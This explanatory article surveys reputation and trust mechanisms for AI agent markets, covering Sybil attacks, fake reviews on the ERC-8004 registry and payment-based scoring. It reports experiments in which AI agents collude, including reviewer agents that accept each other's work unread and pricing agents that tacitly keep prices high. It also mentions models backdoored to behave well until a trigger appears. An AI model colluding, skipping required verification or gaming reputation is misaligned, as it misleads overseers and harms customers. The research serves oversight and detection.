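Friedman and Resnick proved that if there are even a few malicious players or occasional mistakes, no stable convention achieves much more cooperation than dues do. For example, trusting newcomers until somebody cheats, and distrusting them only for a while afterwards, would otherwise lose less cooperation than dues. But one malicious player, or one person who presses the wrong key, can set off distrust of everyone new.

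An overseer can impose dues on an unknown agent by giving it small tasks, a low spending limit and full checking. The overseer could instead charge an entry fee, which wastes less because somebody else receives the money. But to deter cheating, the fee has to exceed what an agent can gain before it is caught. A $10 registration fee would do little to deter an agent that could steal $10,000, while a $10,000 fee or deposit would shut out many small operators.

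### Why copying the rating network works

Dues and fees make new identities less attractive, but Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that a large class of scoring formulas cannot make extra identities useless. Their theorem covers symmetric scores, which depend only on the pattern of ratings and not on the agents' names. Totals, averages and EigenTrust without pre-trusted members are all symmetric. Under any such score, an attacker with enough fake identities can match the score of the best agent in the network.

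In the proof, the attacker copies the whole network by creating one fake identity for every real participant and having the fakes rate one another as the real participants do. Every real agent then has a double in the same position, and a score that depends only on position must treat the two alike. The attacker owns all the doubles, including the top agent's. But the attacker needs much less than a full copy. *Network Economics* (Loiseau, 2016) gives a stronger version of the theorem, in which no symmetric score can fully protect the ranking against even one extra identity.

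A small example shows the attack and a way to escape it. An overseer, O, has had $10 of satisfactory dealings with agent A and $4 with agent B, and B has had $3 with A. An attacker creates O′, A′ and B′ and copies these links among them.

| Real link | Fake link | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| O trusts A | O′ trusts A′ | $10 |
| O trusts B | O′ trusts B′ | $4 |
| B trusts A | B′ trusts A′ | $3 |

If an agent's score is the total trust it receives, A and A′ both score 13. Now suppose O calculates its own scores by maximum flow. It treats each link as a pipe whose capacity is the amount of trust, and scores each agent by the most that could flow to it from O. A can receive $10 directly and $3 through B, so it still scores 13. No pipe leads from O to A′, so A′ scores 0.

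To improve on this, the attacker has to win the trust of somebody O trusts. Suppose B buys something from A′ for $2 and is satisfied. Now $2 can flow from O through B to A′, so A′ scores 2. If the attacker then creates 1,000 more identities that each trust A′ with $1,000, the total trust A′ receives rises above $1 million, but its flow score is still 2, because everything that flows from O to the attacker's identities has to pass through the $2 link from B. A set of links that all the flow must pass through is called a cut, and the attacker can't increase the cut's capacity by doing anything on its own side.

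The theorem doesn't apply to maximum flow, because maximum flow isn't symmetric. It measures trust from one particular observer, and an attacker's copy of that observer doesn't count. EigenTrust's pre-trusted members also break the symmetry, but the same members serve the whole network. *Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting* (Tran, Min and colleagues, 2009) applies the same principle to votes. Its system, SumUp, aims to limit the number of bogus votes to the number of links attackers have into the network of real users.

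The protection limits each fake identity's score, but all 1,000 identities behind the $2 link could have a score of 2 at once. It also doesn't fully protect the ranking, as Loiseau notes. Suppose agent C scores 3, of which 2 flows through A′. If A′ withdraws its trust in C, C's score falls to 1 and A′ overtakes it. Scoring each agent by its single best path from the observer avoids this, because an agent whose best path runs through A′ already ranks no higher than A′. An overseer with no past dealings has no links to start from, so the method gives it no scores.

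### What an open registry looks like

ERC-8004 is a standard for registering and reviewing AI agents on blockchains, which are shared public ledgers that anyone can write to for a fee. Anyone may register an agent, and anyone may review it except its owner and the owner's authorised operators. An owner can get around that rule by opening another wallet, or blockchain account. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* measured the registry on three blockchains from its launch in early 2026 until 13 May. By then the registry held 173,473 registrations, but only 3% to 15% of them, depending on the blockchain, had a valid description that listed at least one service.

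| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Reviews from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no other reviews | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of a review | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |

On each blockchain, at least 98.7% of reviews came with no evidence that the reviewer had paid the agent or given it a task. A single review can also drastically lower an agent's score, because the registry's built-in summary is a plain average and the registry puts almost no limit on the size of a rating. The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 reviews averaging 99.9, and one more review of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero.

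To find coordinated reviewers, the researchers looked at where each wallet first got its money. A new wallet can't pay fees until someone sends it some of the blockchain's currency. The researchers grouped reviewers whose first funds came from the same source, either directly or through other wallets. They ignored money from smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain.

This method can flag innocent people. Customers of a currency exchange often receive their first funds from one of the exchange's wallets, so strangers who use the same exchange look like a single party unless someone removes the exchange's wallets separately. Ignoring smart contracts does not exclude these wallets, because they are usually ordinary ones. The same problem occurs when a company pays the first fees for its users. Tracing funds back through several wallets makes such accidental links more likely.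 The 59.2% figure for BNB Smart Chain is also based on a small sample, 45 of 76 reviewers.

It can also miss guilty ones. An attacker could fund each wallet from a different source, or through a smart contract. The researchers found that one operator on Base had used a contract to fund 80 wallets. Each wallet gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of the wallets then did nothing further. A rule that ignores contract funding would not connect these wallets.

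The behavior of the flagged groups suggests that many of them were coordinated. On BNB Smart Chain, one source had funded 20 reviewers who wrote 21,863 reviews of 312 agents, about three quarters of all the reviews there. Almost three quarters of their scores were exactly 70. Coordination doesn't prove fraud, however, because a company that tests agents automatically from 20 wallets might leave a similar trail. Among agents that also had other reviews, the flagged reviews raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. The percentages are therefore better evidence that the scores contain few independent opinions than that most reviewers are committing fraud.

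There is little to steal so far, since the median agent on Base with traceable payments had received only 70 cents. That is still 259 times the cost of a review, and one top-scoring review was enough to raise the median agent's score above 90.

### Making a false reputation cost real money

Payments are harder to fake than reviews if the money has to go to someone the attacker doesn't control. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) builds a reputation system on this principle, using records from x402, a standard that lets software pay for online services automatically. The records cover 66 million payments over 157 days, worth $6.1 million in total, with a median of one cent.

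Anduin rates a new provider for one particular buyer. It starts with the providers the buyer has already paid, finds their other customers, and checks which new providers those customers have paid. An attacker can create fake customers and have them pay its own provider at almost no cost, since the money comes back. But the fake customers count only if they have also paid a provider the buyer already uses, and the attacker doesn't get that money back.

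The system comes in three versions. Suppose the buyer has paid a familiar provider $4. One other customer has paid $8 to that provider and $8 to a new one, and a second customer has paid $1 to each. The first version, plain maximum flow, gives the new provider a score of 4, because all the flow has to pass through the buyer's $4 link. The second lets each customer use that link separately, which gives 4 + 1 = 5. The third doubles the link's capacity to 8 because there are two customers, and lets them share it in any proportion, which gives 8. Ramji and colleagues proved that in all three versions an attacker's score cannot exceed the amount its fake customers have paid to outside providers.

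They tested the system on 813 real buyers, each of whom later paid an established provider for the first time, and simulated the attackers. The table shows how often each method ranked the buyer's actual choice first, and how much an attacker would have to spend to get its own provider to the top, or into the top 25, of all 813 buyers' lists.

| Ranking method | Chosen provider ranked first | Cost of first place | Cost of top 25 |
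|---|---|---|---|
| Total use by all buyers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Spending by customers with a shared provider | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Number of customers with a shared provider | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Anduin, plain flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Anduin, separate links | 20.0% | $4,330 | $494 |
| Anduin, pooled links | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

The third method is standard for shop recommendations. Anduin's pooled version predicted buyers' choices about as well and cost 23 times as much to manipulate. The $8,259 is 20% of what the 813 buyers had spent in the previous 90 days.

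That is an improvement, but the 20% applies only to an attacker who wants first place with every buyer. Reaching the top 25, on lists that average 381 providers, costs 1.3% of the buyers' spending. The biggest buyer had spent $12,612, and an attacker could take first place on its list for $291, or 2.3% of that amount. The attack costs less than these figures if the attacker can use or resell the services it buys.

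The guarantee assumes that the attacker controls none of the providers the buyer already uses and that no honest customer has ever paid the attacker's provider. It therefore does not cover a provider that serves customers well for a year and then starts to cheat. The test measured whether Anduin could predict which provider a buyer would pay, which is weaker than showing that the provider did good work. Ramji and colleagues did this research at Circle, which issues USDC, the digital dollar buyers used for most of these payments. Circle has a commercial interest in payment records proving useful.

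### Limiting how much fake identities can take

With a reputation score, the buyer must still decide how much money to risk. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) uses the trust network to set that limit. The system allows a payment only if the links between buyer and seller have enough spare capacity to carry it, and it reserves that capacity until the buyer reports how the deal went. A good or neutral report releases the capacity, and a bad one uses it up permanently.

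This fixes one of the weaknesses of plain maximum flow. In the earlier example, 1,000 fake identities behind a $2 link could each have a score of 2, so buyers relying on the scores might risk $2,000 in total. Under AgentValve, the first $2 payment fills the link, and no further payment can pass until the buyer reports. In tests with 10,000 fake identities, the amount at risk never exceeded the capacity of the links into the attacker's part of the network. Two simpler rules, based on counts and on volume, would have authorised 10,000 times as much.

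This protection also blocks some payments between honest agents. Zhang, Luo and Kate built a test network of 1,055 participants from real Ethereum transactions and tried 100 payments between randomly chosen pairs. AgentValve allowed 41% of them with paths of up to six links, and 50% with up to ten. Most of the refusals were unavoidable, because the network did not have enough trust to carry 44% of the payments by any route. In denser artificial networks, nearly all payments went through. A young market, where buyers and sellers have few past dealings, is likely to be more like the Ethereum-based network.

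AgentValve's fees also make it practical only for purchases much larger than those typical in Anduin's data, where the median payment was one cent. At the prices the researchers used, processing a payment over a single direct link cost roughly 4 to 21 cents.

The limit also applies only at any one moment, so losses can add up over time. If a cheated buyer doesn't notice before the reporting deadline, the system counts the deal as neutral and releases the capacity, and the attacker can cheat again through the same link. Good reports can also increase the capacity of the attacker's links, so patient attackers can earn more room to cheat. Malicious buyers can destroy capacity along the path to honest sellers by giving them bad reports. Zhang and colleagues prove that, when paths have at most ten links, each dollar an attacker has paid to honest agents can destroy at most nine dollars of capacity,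 which is still a good rate for someone who wants to disrupt a market.

### Tying agents to accountable operators

The flow-based systems are designed for cases where nobody knows who is behind an identity. The alternative is to trace identities to whoever runs them. In early 2026, researchers at the security company Wiz traced 1.5 million agents registered on Moltbook, the social platform for AI agents, to about 17,000 people, an average of 88 agents each. Running that many agents is not an attack in itself, and a fleet has many identities by design, but it becomes a problem when each agent counts as a separate customer, reviewer or voter.

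An agent ID would let others trace an agent to the operator responsible for it. An overseer could then combine the records of all of an operator's agents, which makes whitewashing pointless unless the operator can change its own identity too. The overseer could also give each operator one vote, however many agents the operator runs. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* similarly recommends that ERC-8004 limit the influence of each responsible party instead of each wallet, and bar owners from reviewing their agents through other wallets they funded.

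If operators are also easy to invent, this only moves the problem. A personhood credential is meant to prevent that by showing that its holder is a real person with no other credential of the same kind, without revealing who they are. The idea predates today's AI agents. Friedman and Resnick proposed "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers, which would give each person a single pseudonym for each community, unconnected to their real name. Ford and Strauss (2008) suggested handing out pseudonyms at gatherings that people attend in person. These gatherings come close to meeting Douceur's conditions because nobody can attend two of them if they all take place at the same time.

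Checking people is slow, however. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that an authority must ensure, manually or face to face, that each person gets only one certificate, and must also detect and cancel lost or stolen ones. Some people will fail any check because they lack documents, live far from an office or distrust the issuer, and they would be shut out of any market that required a credential.

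How much privacy people lose depends on the design. If every agent carries its operator's legal name, anyone can link what a person's agents do in one place to what they do in another. Friedman and Resnick mention whistleblowers, political dissidents and people with stigmatised illnesses among those who need to keep parts of their lives separate. A credential that reveals only that its holder is one person avoids much of this problem, but it also makes it harder to hold that person responsible for serious harm. As a compromise, the issuer can keep the name and disclose it only under a court order, but users then have to trust the issuer. Doing without credentials doesn't guarantee privacy either. Anduin, for example, works because everyone can see which providers each wallet has paid.

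A credential also doesn't show that its holder is honest or competent. People can sell or rent their credentials, so a fake identity costs whatever a willing stranger charges. That might be a few dollars, which is far more than the 0.27 cents a review costs on Base but little compared with a large theft. Companies are a separate problem, because in many countries one person can set up several.

It therefore seems sensible to base identification requirements on what an identity is used for. A buyer of one-cent services doesn't need the seller's name if it can lose only a little. An operator that wants its agents to count as separate reviewers or voters should have to show that a different person is behind each one, and an operator that wants its agent to handle large sums should have to be traceable. Even a perfect register of operators would not stop two real people with valid credentials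 from agreeing to praise each other's agents.

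## How does collusion distort trust, and can it be detected?

Collusion occurs when several agents or operators coordinate for a shared gain against the purpose of the rules they work under. Identity checks can expose a Sybil attack, but they do not prevent collusion, because colluders really are different parties. Collusion also differs from correlated error, such as two reviewers overlooking the same bug, because colluders coordinate. For example, two reviewers collude if each accepts the other's code unread because it expects the same favour in return.

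Collusion is explicit when the parties agree on it in words, and tacit when each adjusts to what the others do without communicating. Two shops can keep their prices high because each has learned that the other will match a price cut. AI agents can collude in either way without intending to. Reid and colleagues use "colluding" to describe a pattern of behaviour and its effects, which is enough for an overseer who wants to know whether the agents' reports about one another are still useful.

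### What collusion does to the evidence

The simplest effect of collusion is inflated praise. Suppose two agents each have 5 good and 5 bad reports from real customers, so each has a Beta score of 50%. If each then gives the other 40 good reports, both scores rise to 88%.

Colluders can also lower a rival's score. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a market simulated at Microsoft, with agents acting for 300 businesses and up to 100 customers. It tested several tricks, including a restaurant's false warning about food poisoning at its competitors. A single seller made that claim, but a false claim becomes more convincing when several agents repeat it. In *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), groups of agents scheduled meetings while some of them spread the same lie, such as that one participant was away all week. Belief in the lie rose roughly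 in proportion to the number of agents repeating it, although the schedule itself was less affected.

Reviewers who approve each other's work whatever its quality make the record look better than it should. Suppose an agent gets 10 tasks in 100 wrong. An honest reviewer who catches 8 of the errors accepts 92 tasks, 2 of them wrong. A colluding reviewer accepts all 100, including the 10 that are wrong, which raises the agent's apparent success rate from 92% to 100%.

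Collusion may also leave the measured result unchanged. In another of Nakamura and colleagues' tests, agents ran a simulated hospital, and the researchers told some of them to favour their own group. When the group included the agent that controlled supplies, its members usually did better than the others. The hospital's overall score was about the same as with honest agents, so an overseer who tracked only that score would have missed the collusion.

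### Paying for honest reports

One response to false reports is to pay for honest ones, but often there is no right answer to check them against. Paying reporters when their reports agree doesn't work. Suppose half of all products are good and half are poor, and that 85% of buyers like a good product and 45% like a poor one. A buyer who dislikes a product should still expect a 54% chance that the next buyer will like it. If a site pays for agreement, the unhappy buyer can expect to earn more by reporting satisfaction.

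Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, proposed a solution called peer prediction. A review site uses each buyer's report to update its forecast of another buyer's report, and pays the first buyer according to the forecast's accuracy. The forecast chance that the other buyer will be satisfied is 54% after a report of "disliked" and 71% after a report of "liked". An unhappy buyer believes 54% is right, so telling the truth produces the better forecast. Under one standard scoring formula, the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, the buyer's expected score is −0.69 for the truth and −0.75 for a lie. Miller and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest.

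Payments that make honest reporting an equilibrium can also create equilibria in which agents collude. *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (Jurca and Faltings, 2014) gives an example with two clients of the same plumber. Good plumbers satisfy 90% of clients and bad ones 15%, and this plumber has an 80% chance of being good. Each client receives $1.54 if both report good work, $2.62 if both report bad work, and nothing if they disagree. If the other client is honest, telling the truth earns about $1 more than lying, whichever kind of work the client saw. Two honest clients earn $1.40 each on average. But if both always say "good", they earn $1.54 each, and neither can gain by changing its report alone. If both always say "bad", they earn $2.62 each.

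Jurca and Faltings solve this by comparing each report with at least four others and paying the most when almost all of the others match it, but not all. Even a good plumber disappoints some clients, so unanimity is a little suspicious. For example, with five clients, a site could pay $6 for a good report if exactly three of the other four are good, and $5 for a bad report if exactly one of the other four is good. Honesty is still an equilibrium, and the table shows what clients earn on average if they all follow the same strategy.

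| Strategy of all clients | Compared with one other report | Compared with four other reports |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | $1.40 | $1.58 |
| Always say "good" | $1.54 | $0 |
| Always say "bad" | $2.62 | $0 |
| Say the opposite of the truth | $1.94 | $1.43 |

This five-client scheme also holds up against smaller groups that always say "good". If one to four clients do so while the rest are honest, they earn less than $1.58 each. But four clients who always say "bad" earn $3.75 each, because the fifth usually supplies the one good report they need. Even two clients can beat the scheme, averaging $2.06, if one always says "good" and the other always says "bad".

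Jurca and Faltings therefore use a computer to search for payments that also satisfy conditions like these. The size of the coalition that the payments can withstand depends on whether its members can play different roles and share their earnings. If all the reporters collude and can pay one another, no scheme works, because they are equivalent to one party that controls every identity.

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, instead rewards answers that are more common than the respondents collectively predicted. If everyone says "good" and predicts that everyone will, the answer is no more common than predicted, so agreement alone earns no reward.

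Peer prediction has a further weakness when the reporters are AI agents. Miller and colleagues assume that buyers' experiences are independent of each other once the product's quality is fixed. Agents with a shared bias break this assumption. The bias helps them predict each other's reports, and the site pays them for predicting well.

### Reviewers that stop enforcing a rule

*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) studied pairs of agents that review each other's work. In each round, both agents checked a piece of code for bugs and then accepted or rejected the other's check. They could accept only after seeing the other's complete log, but the logs ran from 2,000 to 24,000 characters and messages could hold only 200. The rule therefore required them to reject every time. However, the agents earned 10 points for each verdict that matched whether the other's work was correct, so accepting usually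 earned more points.

Agents that were never rewarded always rejected each other's summaries, but with the reward, many pairs began to accept them. Some pairs agreed on this openly, with messages such as "let's agree to accept if our conclusions seem reasonable", while in others an agent relaxed the rule on its own. Cahyono saved 15 such pairs for each of three models and continued each pair under different conditions. The table shows how often both agents accepted.

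| Condition | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops and agents are told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Each acceptance costs 10 points, no explanation | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Same penalty, with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops and both memories are wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Stopping the reward or adding a penalty often failed to end the collusion, but wiping both agents' memories always ended it. When only the private reflections, the past messages or the reasons for past verdicts were removed, the collusion continued in eight of nine combinations of model and removed part.

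Replacing one of the agents helped only partly. When the reward had stopped, the newcomer always rejected unverified work, so the pair no longer colluded, but the remaining agent still accepted it in 73%, 99% and 56% of its verdicts, depending on the model. When the reward continued, collusion often returned. It formed again within five rounds in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs where the newcomer ran on a different model.

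"Collusion" may be a harsh word for this behaviour. The agents could not satisfy the rule, and a summary is some evidence that the work is correct. When Cahyono lifted the message limit and planted faulty work, the agents read the logs and accepted only 2 of 135 faulty checks. They had learned to skip a required step, but there is no sign that they would knowingly pass bad work. The overseer still has a problem, because an acceptance no longer means that anyone has read the log. But the remedy that worked best was to make the rule possible to follow. The results may overstate how persistent the habit is, since Cahyono used only pairs that had started colluding within ten rounds.

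### Sellers that keep prices high without a message

Tacit collusion is easiest to study in prices, because economists can calculate the competitive price, at which no seller could earn more in a single round by changing only its own price. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeats an experiment by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer in which two agents set prices for 300 rounds. The agents saw each other's past prices and their own sales and profits, but they could not exchange messages, and nobody told them to collude. Agents running on GPT-4 charged more than the competitive price. They charged much more when their instructions stressed long-run profit than when the instructions mentioned that undercutting a rival increases sales.

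To test why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues went back to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's notes with text expressing worry about a price war. The agent then set higher prices than it had the first time, which suggests that expecting retaliation helps keep prices up.

Garra's version, which used DeepSeek-V3.1, showed a weaker effect. The competitive price was 1.47, and a monopolist would have charged 1.93. Average prices exceeded the competitive level in 76% of runs with the profit-focused instructions and 29% with the other instructions. A written warning against collusion lowered prices, but not to the competitive level. Deducting expected legal damages from the agents' profits brought prices close to that level, and adding a third seller that set random prices worked best.

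Collusion also depends on how alike the sellers are. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026), two agents told to maximise long-run profit charged 22% more than the competitive price. The excess fell to 10% when one agent was told to consider only the short run, and to 7% when one had less access to its rival's past prices. But pairing a large model with a smaller one hardly reduced it (21%), because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead. The excess rose to 36% with three sellers, then fell to 11% with four and 3% with five.

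Communication can make collusion faster or more open. In two simulations from *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), three sellers could exchange messages. In one, a seller tried a higher price and the others followed, step by step, while in the other, the sellers agreed at the outset to fix prices. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) found that sellers colluded more when they could message each other, but that more collusion often went with lower profits. An overseer who looks only for unusually high profits could therefore miss the collusion.

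### Talk without effect

Agents whose messages appear collusive may not act on those messages. Nakamura and colleagues tested this with 19 models. Teams of agents worked on a shared task, such as dividing up software tickets. In some runs, two randomly chosen members got a private channel, but the instructions did not suggest using it to collude. The researchers compared each of these runs with a matched run in which everyone used one public channel.

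Researchers measured collusion in two ways. First, an AI judge, GPT-5.4, read the agents' messages and rated them from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 5 (clear collusion). The second measure, coalition advantage, used the agents' choices. It compared how much the pair could have gained by choosing differently with how much the other agents could have gained by doing so.

With a private channel, the judge's rating of the pair's talk rose by an average of 0.51 points across all the models (95% interval 0.35 to 0.71). The pair's advantage rose by an average of 0.31 on its own scale, but the interval runs from −0.52 to 1.19, so it may not have risen at all. The advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models, and chance alone would produce a rise in about half.

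Some models may be exceptions. Nakamura and colleagues ran 50 more extensive comparisons with GPT-4.1-mini and found a real gain for the pair, although they chose this model because it had already shown a large gain. Gains in some models and losses in others could also cancel out in the average.

Even the private messages may have been innocent. In one, an agent claims a task that suits its skills and suggests that its partner take a different one to avoid duplicating work, as a good teammate would. The judge's scale describes a rating of 2 as coordination that could be normal cooperation. The private channel also gave the pair more room to talk, so the comparison can't separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of extra communication. A second public channel would be a useful control for this.

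### Telling collusion from likeness

Reading agents' reasoning is not enough to tell whether they are colluding. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, cites a study in which the model with the most faithful written reasoning still kept prices above the competitive level. An overseer therefore has to look at what agents do, which is difficult mainly because honest agents also behave alike.

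A statistical test for improbable agreement can mistake honest copies of one model for colluders. Suppose two reviewers each accept 90% of the work they see. If their decisions were independent, they would be expected to agree on 82% of items, or 164 out of 200, and the chance of their agreeing on 190 or more would be less than one in a million. But if their decisions have a correlation of r, the expected agreement is 1 − 0.18(1 − r). Chen measured an error correlation of 0.80 between repeated answers from one model. At that correlation, two honest copies would be expected to agree on 96% of items, or about 193 out of 200, which is more than the 190 that made the first pair look suspicious.

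Several of the experiments show such innocent agreement. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 models to choose among equally good answers. Even when told simply to pick one, the models matched each other more often than people did, and models from the same family matched more often still. In Magentic Marketplace, customers' agents strongly favoured the first offer they received, which gave fast sellers an advantage of 10 to 30 times over better ones. An outside observer could mistake this for an agreement to favour one seller. In Garra's experiment, the two sellers' prices tended to move together even in runs where they stayed close to the competitive level.

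Testing many pairs makes the problem worse. A hundred agents form 4,950 pairs, so a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about 250 pairs even if all the agents were honest. A better test compares the same pair on cases where agreeing would benefit them and cases where it wouldn't. Agents that are merely alike should agree about equally often in both, while colluding agents should agree more often when it benefits them. The two sets of cases must be equally difficult, though, because agents agree more on easy ones.

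Comparing runs with and without communication, as Nakamura and colleagues did, removes much of the effect of the agents' similarity, because they are equally similar in both. But honest agents also coordinate better when they can talk, so the overseer should check whether the pair gains at others' expense, not just whether their choices become more similar. The overseer would also need a lot of data, about 75 pairs of runs for an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in GPT-4.1-mini. And the method can't detect tacit collusion, such as that of the pricing agents, because it works without messages.

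Assigning reviewers at random limits what two colluders can gain. If 50 agents review one another, each colluder would review only about 2% of the other's work. Random assignment also lets the overseer check whether a reviewer is more lenient with one agent than with the rest, but this takes time, because a colluder would review only about 20 of its partner's first thousand submissions. Honest reviewers can also fail this test, since AI judges tend to favour models like themselves. The overseer can avoid that false alarm by comparing the suspected partner only with other agents on the same model, but would then miss a fleet whose copies all favour one another.

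In Cahyono's results, agents that had learned to accept unverified work often did so with new partners too, so a check for favouritism would miss their leniency. Rotating these agents among partners could spread the habit as long as it is still rewarded. Planting work with known faults is a more direct test, because it shows whether a reviewer accepts bad work from anyone.

An overseer can also reward agents for reporting collusion, which gives each colluder a reason to betray the others. But agents that are merely alike may be falsely accused. Suppose 1% of pairs collude, and other agents report 90% of the colluding pairs and 5% of the honest ones. Only about 15% of the reports would be correct. It therefore makes sense to reward a report only after an independent check, such as planted faults, has confirmed it. Even then, the reward may not change what agents do. In Cahyono's experiment,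 an unexplained 10-point penalty had no significant effect on any of the three models.

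## Do reputation models carry over to copies of one model?

Reputation systems were built for people and firms. A ride-hailing driver with a low rating gets fewer passengers and may lose access to the app. Passengers use the rating to predict how their next ride will go, and fear of a bad rating gives the driver a reason to behave well. Neither effect obviously carries over to one of a thousand copies of an AI model.

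*Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) argues that reputation models do not carry over to copies of one model. It lists eight conditions that reputation depends on. Four matter most for a group of agents: the rated party keeps one identity, its past behaviour predicts its future behaviour, punishment affects it, and a new identity is hard to get. The paper traces all eight conditions to the human body, which lasts, suffers and cannot be copied.

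### Testing the assumptions on a fleet

A copy may exist for a single task, so it has little record of its own. The name on a record usually lasts longer, but an operator can change the model, instructions, tools or memory behind the name without telling anyone. ERC-8004, a public registry of agents, ties each identity to a blockchain wallet, so an agent keeps its score even if the operator replaces all four.

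It is less clear whether a model will keep behaving the same way. Its weights stay fixed while it is in use, which makes it steadier than a person in one respect, but new instructions can change its behaviour a great deal. Hu and colleagues cite one experiment in which assigning a persona made a model's output up to six times as toxic, and another in which models drifted from their usual character during therapy-style and philosophical conversations. They also cite models that behave well until a hidden trigger appears, and call a score for such agents "systematically misleading". That seems too strong as a general claim, because researchers deliberately trained those models to respond to a trigger. The experiment shows that a good record can mislead, but not how often it does.

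Punishment is a bigger problem, because a low rating doesn't change a model's weights. Hu and colleagues imagine a "virtual jail", in which someone writes into an agent's context that it has been punished. The agent may express regret and promise to do better, but the lesson disappears when the context resets. Still, in Cahyono's experiments with agents that review each other, a penalty that came with an explanation sharply reduced approvals of unverified work for one of the three models. So a penalty can work while an agent remembers it, but it doesn't reach the other copies unless somebody passes it on.

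New identities are also nearly free, so an operator can whitewash a bad rating in seconds by deleting the copy and starting an identical one. A fleet can build a good reputation quickly, too. A thousand copies that each complete one small job a minute have 60,000 successes after an hour, and the operator can then use that record to win one large job and cheat on it.

Hu and colleagues conclude that reputation is "structurally inapplicable" to language-model agents. They want overseers to restrict and monitor agents as they act instead of rating them afterwards.

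### Rating something that lasts

An overseer could respond by attaching the record to something that lasts longer than a copy. *AI Identity* (2026) distinguishes the trained model, the configured agent (the model with particular instructions and tools) and the running process, which may be one of thousands with the same configuration. A hash, a short code computed from a file, can show whether the weights or instructions have changed. The overseer could also attach the record to the operator or the developer, who last longer than any of these and have something to lose.

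| Record attached to | How long it lasts | What a bad record can lead to |
|---|---|---|
| Running copy | Often one task or session | The copy may behave better while it remembers |
| Configured agent | Until someone changes a part | The operator can repair or withdraw it |
| Model version | Until the developer retrains or retires it | The developer can correct it, and buyers can avoid it |
| Operator | Often years | The operator can lose customers or face legal claims |
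| Developer | Often years | The developer can lose sales or face legal claims |

Overseers could rate the operator of a fleet of agents, much as passengers judge an airline without knowing its pilots. Hu and colleagues object that a company's reputation works only because there are people behind it, shareholders who lose money and executives who face prosecution. But a company that runs a fleet of agents has shareholders and executives too, so their argument supports rating the operator.

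Their better objection is that there may be no suitable operator to rate. Today's commercial AI services have one, but as agents delegate to other agents, the person nominally in charge may take the blame for conduct they could not control. Some agents may have no human operator at all, because another agent created them or their owner abandoned them. This is a serious problem in an open environment, but it matters much less to a company that runs its own fleet on a known developer's model.

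Hu and colleagues' proposed remedy, configuration binding, also brings them closer to the view they reject, because it is a reputation system for configurations. It would use cryptography to tie an agent's identity to its model, instructions, tools and memory, and any change to these would trigger a new evaluation and reset the agent's reputation. Under a strict version of this rule, an agent that stores something in memory after every task could never build a record. Hu and colleagues leave open which changes should count.

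Hu and colleagues also rely on Perrier and Bennett (2025). *Agent Identity Evals* describes language-model agents as stateless, random and sensitive to prompts, and Hu and colleagues report that its tests gave agents an identifiability score of 0.0. Those tests concern whether an agent keeps a stable identity over time. An overseer who logs an agent's weights and instructions can attach a track record to them even if the agent has no stable sense of who it is.

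Sanctions on an operator deter cheating only if the operator would lose more than it gains. In *Tempting the Agent* (2026), cheating brings in money now but sacrifices the existing reputation and means paying to build a new one. A fleet makes cheating more tempting because it can cheat many customers before the first one complains. Suppose an operator's good name is worth $50,000 in future profit, and cheating on one job brings in $10. Cheating one customer is not worth the risk, but an operator whose fleet has 10,000 jobs under way can cheat on all of them at once and take $100,000.

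An operator's record can also miss evidence from other operators' agents. Hu and colleagues cite the 2025 AI Agent Index, which found that most of the agents it covered relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Two operators with separate reputations may be running the same weights, so one operator's failure can be a warning about the other's agents. An overseer therefore needs one record for the model version, to help predict behaviour, and another for the operator, who can respond to sanctions.

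A developer's record is less useful for judging a new version, because it contains so few releases. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) consider a development method that has produced n successful products and no failures. An observer with no other knowledge should expect the next product to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight good releases, the ninth still has a one-in-ten chance of being bad. They think even this is probably optimistic, since the next product may differ from the earlier ones in some important way.

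### What copying improves

When copies are alike, an overseer can learn their average failure rate quickly. Suppose a thousand copies each complete 100 tasks without a failure. Each record alone gives an upper bound of 3% on that copy's failure rate, while pooling all 100,000 tasks gives a bound of 0.003% on the average rate. The overseer can apply this estimate to a new copy from the start, instead of the 50% that the Beta system assigns to an agent with no record.

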